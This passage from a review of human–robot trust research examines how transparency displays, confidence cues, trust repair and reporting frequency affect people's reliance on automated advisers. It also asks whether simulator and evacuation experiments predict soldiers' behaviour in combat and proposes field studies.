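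The placement of information also seems to matter. The review describes three experiments by Skraaning and Jamieson with licensed nuclear operators. When information about the automation appeared beside the components it controlled, or the automation announced what it was doing, operators reported less workload and responded faster. When an agent ran the whole plant and its activities appeared on separate displays, operators became worse at detecting deviations. Vogl and colleagues' aviators also had to look away from their tasks to read the transparent panel.

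Rajabiyazdi's *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* pooled effect sizes from ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average. A meta-analysis combines effect sizes, whereas a count of positive and negative results gives a small, noisy study as much weight as a large one. Transparency could still affect performance, because if reasons help people in one task and mislead them in another, the average can be close to zero. The RoboLeader experiments suggest that one extra detail can determine whether reasons help or mislead.

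More recent work has not settled the matter. Van de Merwe's later dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, tested displays for autonomous ships avoiding collisions and found effects on awareness and performance but not on workload. Johnson's *Teaming With Technology* (2025) pooled studies from 2000 to 2025 of adaptive automation in industrial settings and found that it reliably reduced workload and moderately improved performance. Johnson's results are more encouraging than those of the Army's aviator experiment, but they concern automation that takes over work, and average performance doesn't show whether people caught more of the automation's mistakes.

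### Practice with a machine that makes errors

Seeing a machine fail might teach people when to doubt it, or just put them off using it, as it did Dzindolet's students. Tatasciore and colleagues' second experiment offers some indirect evidence on this. Its 88 students completed three blocks of 50 missions and learned after every mission whether the Recommender had been right. By the start of the last block, they had seen it give wrong advice about 20 times.

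In the first block, students with high-transparency displays did no better than those with low-transparency displays. In the last block, the high-transparency group was better at telling good advice from bad (d = 0.60, a moderate difference), accepted more correct advice and decided faster. Acceptance of correct advice rose with practice for every display, so 20 visible errors did not lead to disuse. But students did not get significantly better at rejecting bad advice, the skill that training on errors is supposed to improve.

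These students were also getting better at the task itself, so the improvement may have had little to do with seeing errors. A proper test would give two groups equal practice, one with a machine that fails and one with a machine that never does, and then give both the same faulty machine. Even so, the result is a good reason not to judge a display by one short session. Practice may not help everyone equally, since *The benefits of automation transparency* (2025) found that greater transparency helped only people with higher attentional control capacity use automation more accurately.

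Telling people about a machine in advance can also lead them to use it more. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) tested people who used an imperfect aid to avoid collisions in a simplified ship simulation. Those who learned beforehand which features of the situation the aid used followed more of its advice and performed better. Like the explanation given to Dzindolet's students, this is a remedy for disuse, not overtrust.

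### Cues for the moments when dependence looks wrong

A system could warn someone only when they seem about to depend on it too much or too little. *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (2020) proposes modelling a person's trust and workload together and varying the display's transparency accordingly. For example, the display might add detail when trust looks too high and remove it when the person is overloaded.

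Such a system needs an estimate of the person's trust and a sign that its advice is wrong, and both are hard to get. The reconnaissance-robot experiments found that how often people follow advice is a poor measure of their trust. A machine that could detect that its advice was wrong would give different advice, so in practice the sign has to come from the machine's uncertainty.

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* describes an experiment in which McGuirl and Sarter (2006) tested this kind of cue with pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft. Some pilots saw the aid's confidence in each case, while others knew only its overall reliability. Those who saw its confidence in each case followed less of the wrong advice, but many of them rejected all low-confidence advice, including advice that was right.

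That crude strategy worked because the aid was right only 25% of the time when its confidence was low, so a pilot who always did the opposite would have been right 75% of the time. The Recommender's "somewhat confident" label meant it was right 60% of the time, so a student who rejected all such advice would have been wrong more often than right. This difference probably explains much of why the labels helped pilots but not students. When doubtful advice is still more likely right than wrong, a warning can improve decisions only if people then check the advice, and the students did not check it well enough. Pharmer and colleagues also found no benefit from showing confidence estimates beside an aid's recommendations.

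Cues may be more useful to people who are too busy to check everything. According to the 2024 paper, graded alarms have improved performance in experiments where people had a second task, which the students in its own experiment did not have. But Wickens and Colcombe's student pilots also had a second task, and a graded alert brought them no general benefit.

### Repairing trust, or settling for enough

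After a failure, a robot can apologise, explain itself, deny fault or promise to do better. Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, cite a review by Esterwood and Robert that found mixed results for all four strategies and none that was clearly best. Apologies worked better soon after the failure, and explanations worked less well after severe failures. The West Point cadets' trust hardly changed when their robot admitted its mistakes.

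Webb and Hunt also describe their group's experiment in which 22 people each searched an area of about 200 square metres with two wheeled robots. In one condition, the researchers deliberately cut communication with the robots for a time. One participant said, "Once you've broken the trust, there is no trust." Changes in people's trust scores correlated with how closely their movements matched those of the robot they used most. Webb and Hunt suggest that a robot could monitor this match during a mission to detect falling trust early. However, the measure is unproven, and a person's movements may also diverge from the robot's because the ground is rough or the task has changed. The experiment did not record whether people accepted good advice and rejected bad advice.

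They mainly argue that teams should aim for enough trust for the task at hand, which they call "satisficing" trust. The amount needed changes during a mission even if the robot makes no mistakes. A person might let a slow robot map an empty building but want much more assurance before letting a drone fly near civilians. When trust is too low for the task, the team can try to raise it, or a person can take more control so that the task requires less trust. When trust is too high, the robot can warn of its limits.

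Taking more control is useful when trust is low because it offers an alternative to persuading soldiers to trust the robot. Soldiers at Fort Carson who drove their prototype robots by hand were already doing something like this. But a mission may require more trust than the robot's reliability justifies. If a squad can finish on time only by following a mine detector that misses one mine in five, raising trust to a "sufficient" level would get people killed. Webb and Hunt allow for this by including ways to lower trust, but a team still has to know how reliable the robot is before deciding whether to raise or lower trust, so their approach cannot replace calibration.

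### How often a robot should report

A soldier can judge a robot only by what it reports, but each report takes attention from other tasks. In *Soldier–Robot Team Communication*, a study for the Army Research Laboratory, Barber, Abich and colleagues (2018) asked soldiers how often and in what form a robot teammate should send status updates, and examined how these preferences related to task performance and situation awareness.

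Mobility Engineering Technology's *Soldier-Robot Team Communication*, a trade summary of the study, reports that soldiers preferred short text summaries but also liked having other formats available. It favours a robot that adjusts how often it shares information to the difficulty of the soldier's main task.

Preferences are a reasonable starting point for an interface, but they are weak evidence about errors, as the usability ratings for RoboLeader showed. Fewer reports also mean that the soldier has to assume silence means all is well, when it can also mean a broken radio link, as the Wingman crews and the people searching with two robots found. A robot that reports less when its teammate is busy would therefore need a simple signal, such as a steady light on the display, to show that it is still connected.

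## Whether simulated experiments predict behaviour in combat

A designer who chooses a display based on these experiments assumes that soldiers in combat will respond to it much as students did in a simulator. The extent to which a result holds outside the experiment that produced it is called external validity. In these experiments, it depends on who took part, what task they did, which robot they worked with and what they stood to lose.

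### People

The table groups the main experiments by who took part, with the number of people in brackets.

| Participants | Simulated machine | Real machine |
|---|---|---|
| Students | Contrast detector (91), tank alerts (24), squad robot in 2015 (45), IMPACT follow-up (53), Recommender (131, 73 and 88) | None |
| Students and other local people | RoboLeader (60 and 60) | None |
| Students and online workers | Tanks marked in pictures (140) | None |
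| Online workers | Reconnaissance robot (140, one on active duty) | None |
| Cadets | Reconnaissance robot (61), Wingman gunnery (24) | Spot (357) |
| Army aviators | Automation at two levels of reliability (17), task handovers (24) | None |
| Soldiers and Marines | Rifle identification system (12) | Wingman (8), Fort Carson (12) |

Most comparisons between displays come from students and online workers, always with simulated machines. The evidence about real robots comes from soldiers and cadets, but no one at Fort Carson tested half of the crews with a different display. Soldiers there rated their robots far lower than students rated a simulated one, so the difference could be due to the people, the robot or the job. The cadet results only partly fill this gap in the evidence, because cadets are more like students than an experienced crew.

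### Task

Most participants worked with their machine for only a single session, but a soldier who used the same robot for months would learn what terrain it handles badly and hear what the rest of the platoon thinks of it. Even within one session, the Recommender's more transparent display helped students only after practice.

*Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with long exposure, in which 62 US military cadets worked with an adviser for three months in a command-and-control simulation. The adviser, a humanoid robot for 41 cadets and a person for the other 21, helped with tasks such as gathering intelligence and validating targets. Afterwards, the cadets faced an imaginary war dilemma with five options, ranging from saving all the civilians and losing all the soldiers (about 6 million deaths) to saving all the soldiers and losing all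 the civilians (about 4 million deaths).

Cadets chose an option, read their adviser's recommendation to minimise total deaths, and then chose again. Twenty of the 41 cadets with a robot adviser changed their answer, as did 10 of the 21 with a human adviser. The adviser then recommended minimising civilian deaths instead, and 28 of those 30 cadets changed their answer again.

Cadets were evidently still swayed by a robot after three months of working together. No group was meeting the robot for the first time, so the experiment cannot show whether the three months made any difference. The arguments may also have mattered more than who made them. Cadets said they were simply following the adviser in no more than 8% of their written explanations, and no group read the same arguments without an adviser. The dilemma has no agreed right answer, so a change of mind is not evidence of overtrust.

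### Machine

Experimenters choose how often their machine errs. IMPACT's agent was wrong in three missions out of eight, and the tank alerts were wrong 40% of the time. Frequent errors let researchers collect, in an hour or two, enough cases of people accepting wrong advice to analyse. A fielded system may err much less often, or more often. Its error rate can also change with terrain and weather, and its users may not know what the rate is.

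A US Navy experiment, reported in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues, 2025), came closer to field conditions. It tested active-duty personnel trained to search sonar images of the sea floor for threats. The images came from practice missions, with artificial targets added. A program circled possible targets, with detection and false-alarm rates that matched those of systems now in use. The researchers withheld the rates for security reasons. But each set of images held ten targets, while operators on real missions often find none in a whole set. On those missions, a larger share of the program's circles would be false alarms.

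An enemy can also learn to exploit a robot's weaknesses. None of the laboratory experiments had an opponent who could do this, and a fixed schedule of errors does not reproduce it. Suppose a robot's camera misses 5% of gunmen overall but half of those who hide behind wet netting. While few gunmen use netting, a squad can reasonably accept most of the robot's all-clears. If the enemy discovers the weakness and every gunman starts using netting, the robot will miss half of them. The squad's previously well-calibrated trust will then be too high, even though neither the squad nor the robot has changed.

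### Stakes: a robot that fails before a fire

Participants in most of these experiments could lose points, time or a few dollars. They were not in danger, and they didn't have to explain to a commander why they had ignored a correct warning. The Recommender experiments that varied the size of a cash penalty produced conflicting results on whether it changed people's decisions. Research on robots that guide people out of buildings provides a stronger test.

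Robinette and Wagner found in *The Effect of Robot Performance on Human-Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (2015) that people lost a significant amount of trust in a guide robot after it failed once. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (2017), Robinette, Howard and Wagner had people find their way through virtual mazes and choose each time whether to use a robot guide. Wagner's *Modeling the Human Robot Trust Phenomenon* (2018) compares two versions of this task. In one, online participants were paid about $2 and could earn up to $1 more by getting out quickly. In the other, they had to imagine an emergency that their character would survive only by finding the exit in time.

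After the robot guided participants badly once, the number who chose it again fell by 30% when money was at stake and by 50% in the imaginary emergency. People playing for money also said they trusted the robot less, but many kept using it because they thought a poor guide was better than none. The imaginary emergency therefore affected choices more than real money did, which is a reason to doubt experiments that use small bonuses to stand in for danger.

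Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes an emergency the researchers then staged in a real building. A robot led volunteers, most of them college students, to a conference room, where they filled in a survey and read an article. With some volunteers, it first entered the wrong room and circled twice. The researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, they saw the robot, now brightly lit, pointing them towards an exit at the back of the building and away from the marked doorway they had come in by.

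Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) report in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* that all 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, including the 13 who had just seen it perform poorly. That group is small, but if each such person had only an even chance of following the robot, all 13 would do so about once in 8,000 experiments.

Another 16 people took part in follow-up tests in which the robot failed in other ways. For some, the robot stopped on the way to the conference room and a researcher said it had broken down. For others, it pointed to a dark room during the emergency, and most of them still did not leave the way they had come in. Across all the tests, 29 people had seen the robot fail, and 27 of them followed it or stood beside it.

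It is uncertain whether the volunteers followed the robot because they trusted it. By Wagner's definition, trusting someone means choosing to take a risk when a safer option is available, but many volunteers had not noticed the exit sign. Some assumed that the smoke was part of the experiment or did not feel in immediate danger. When the researchers asked, 81% said that following the robot meant they trusted it, but they may have inferred this from having just followed it. Also, a robot that gets lost on the way to a conference room will not necessarily be wrong about fire exits.

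The result is still a reason for caution in predicting behaviour from experiments. The same research group had run the maze experiments and expected people to abandon a robot that had failed. Soldiers often abandoned robots in the field, driving them by hand at Fort Carson and leaving Spot behind in the woods at West Point. But they had a familiar way to do the job without the robot, and usually had time to choose it. A squad caught in an ambush might have neither, and could keep following a failed robot as the people in the smoke did.

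The maze may have been a poor guide because people moved through it with arrow keys and decided whether to use the robot before they set off. *Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* used virtual reality to copy a physical experiment in which a robot tried to lead people past nearby exits to a distant one. It reports that people's choice of exit, evacuation time and trust in the robot closely matched those in the physical building. *Investigating human robot overtrust during crises* similarly reports that people in a virtual active-shooter attack behave much as people did in earlier physical experiments. The researchers are adding equipment that acts on the whole body, partly to give people a reason to avoid pain. These results support using virtual reality in place of a staged emergency, but a staged emergency is also a simulation.

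### Random advice about whether to fire

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tried to make a simulation feel serious by showing participants pictures of children and of the destruction from a drone strike. In each of 12 trials, eight aerial photographs flashed past, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One photograph reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say which one it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed at random. The participant then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

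| | Undergraduates | US adults online |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| First answers that were correct | 72% | 65% |
| Answers changed when the robot disagreed | 58% | 67% |
| Final answers that were correct when the robot disagreed | 54% | 41% |

When the robot agreed, people almost never changed their answers. The undergraduates' choices did not depend on whether the robot was in the room or on a screen, which is mildly reassuring for research that uses simulated robots.

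Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust, and the advice was indeed worthless. They suggest that people could have suspected a fault because the robot disagreed half the time, but this was a weak clue. If a person is right 65% of the time and a robot is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, they will disagree in 41% of trials, or about five in 12. This robot disagreed in six. Nobody told the participants which answers were correct, so they had little other evidence of a fault.

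Deferring to the robot was also reasonable for anyone who believed it was good at the task. An 80% accurate robot would be right in 68% of its disagreements with a 65% accurate person. The online participants rated the robots as more capable than themselves, and people in both experiments mostly changed the answers they were less sure of. Their mistake was to assume the robot was competent without evidence, and soldiers who receive a new system whose error rate they cannot check could easily do the same.

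The experiment is weaker evidence about the effect of stakes. It had no version with trivial consequences, so it cannot show whether the thought of killing civilians made people more or less willing to defer. People were less willing to change an answer from "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse, which suggests they took the task seriously. Holbrook and colleagues say the task does not resemble real military procedures and call for tests with military and police personnel.

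### Sleep loss

Soldiers in combat are often short of sleep, and tired people may check a machine more than rested people do. In an experiment with a simulated life-support system, engineering students who had been awake for more than 20 hours looked at 97% of the readings they needed to verify an aid's diagnosis, compared with 92% when rested. When the aid finally made a mistake, seven of the 16 rested students followed it, but only one of the 16 tired students did. The tired students were slower at a second task, however, so the extra checking probably took attention from other work. The comparison of mistakes also rests on only one wrong diagnosis per student.

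Smith and colleagues found something similar in 36 trained personnel, who stayed awake for about 24 hours and searched sonar images in four sessions, three of them with a program that circled targets. As they tired, their accuracy with the program held steady, but they trusted it less and their confidence became a poorer guide to whether they were right.

Their trust may have fallen because of the program's false alarms rather than fatigue. People had seen more false alarms by the later sessions, and there was no rested comparison group that used the program as often. Nobody worked at night without the program, so it is unclear whether the program kept their accuracy steady.

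Neither experiment showed that tired operators will accept whatever a machine tells them, but both gave people time to check. The volunteers in the smoke had to act quickly, and Wagner cites earlier research that found people in emergencies become passive and accept most instructions. Tiredness and sudden danger may therefore affect trust in opposite ways, and "stress" is too broad a term for predicting either effect.

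### Whether comparisons between designs carry over

One can accept all these doubts and still defend the simulator experiments, because the display that works better for students could also work better for soldiers, even if the two groups trust the robot to different degrees. If naming a hazard helps a student notice that a detour is pointless, it should help a sergeant notice too.

Online workers and cadets did similar tasks with the reconnaissance robot, which allows a partial test of whether results carry over from one group to another. Both groups made many more correct decisions when the robot stated its confidence. However, online workers followed more of its advice, while cadets, who had been accepting nearly all of it, followed less. A researcher who had measured only acceptance would have concluded that stating confidence affected the two groups in opposite ways.

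There is less evidence from experienced people. Licensed nuclear operators benefited from information about automation when it appeared beside the equipment it concerned, which fits the results from students who received explanations about the choice they faced. The results from Army aviators are inconclusive because the averages Vogl and colleagues report contradict their conclusion about workload.

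The evacuation robot is a clear counterexample, because whether it had failed earlier made a large difference in the maze but almost none in the building. Comparisons can fail to carry over when people in the new setting can't act on what they know. In the RoboLeader experiments, the simulation paused while people considered a detour, so they lost no time by reading a reason, whereas a driver under fire might not read it at all.

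Results about displays are most likely to apply to soldiers, such as planners at a command post, who have time to read the displays and another source to check them against. These results are a much weaker guide to what a surprised squad will do.

### Studies that would narrow the gap

The most useful new evidence would be a record of what soldiers do with each recommendation during ordinary exercises. Smith and colleagues' scoring method is a good model. Their participants clicked "Accept" or "Reject" for each circle the program drew, so the researchers could calculate what share of incorrect circles participants accepted and what share of correct ones they rejected. An army could publish both figures without disclosing how often its program errs.

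The log would have to include every recommendation, what the soldier could see at the time and what the soldier did. A log of overrides alone would leave out the cases where a soldier followed bad advice. Exercise staff know where they put the opposing force and the dummy mines, so they could later mark each recommendation as right or wrong.

Such a log would need to be large. It takes about 100 wrong recommendations to estimate, to within 10 percentage points, how often soldiers accept them. A robot that errs 5% of the time would have to make about 2,000 recommendations to produce that many errors, and more would be needed if each soldier tends to respond the same way every time. Planting decoys would produce errors faster, but it might make soldiers more suspicious than they would be in the field.

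Researchers would also be unable to tell from the log why a soldier took over from the robot, which was unclear at Fort Carson too. Brewer and colleagues propose adding measures of the robot and the team to after-action reviews, in which crews discuss an exercise afterwards, and plan to use software designed for crews with robots. If researchers went through the logged decisions in these reviews, they could ask about each one while the crew still remembered it.

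Researchers could also use exercises to test designs, for example by giving a randomly chosen half of the crews a display of the robot's confidence. This would show whether the benefit found with cadets holds for soldiers with a real robot. Running the same crews through a matching simulation would show how well the simulator predicts their behaviour, just as researchers compared a virtual evacuation with a physical one. The opposing force could study the robot between runs and change its tactics, so crews would have to notice when a previously reliable robot had become unreliable.

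Studies of long exposure and fatigue need better comparison groups. Researchers could repeat Tossell and colleagues' three-month programme with recommendations that are objectively right or wrong, and measure cadets' decisions in the first week as well as the last. A sleep-loss experiment needs a rested group that uses the aid just as often. Researchers can also test surprise at a useful scale. In *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation*, Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023) set off a smoke alarm without warning in an experiment with 112 people.

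Ethics rules prevent researchers from putting participants in real danger, so only records from actual operations could show how soldiers treat a robot's advice when their lives depend on it. Even those records would often be incomplete, because a squad that avoids a building after a robot's warning may never find out whether anyone was inside.
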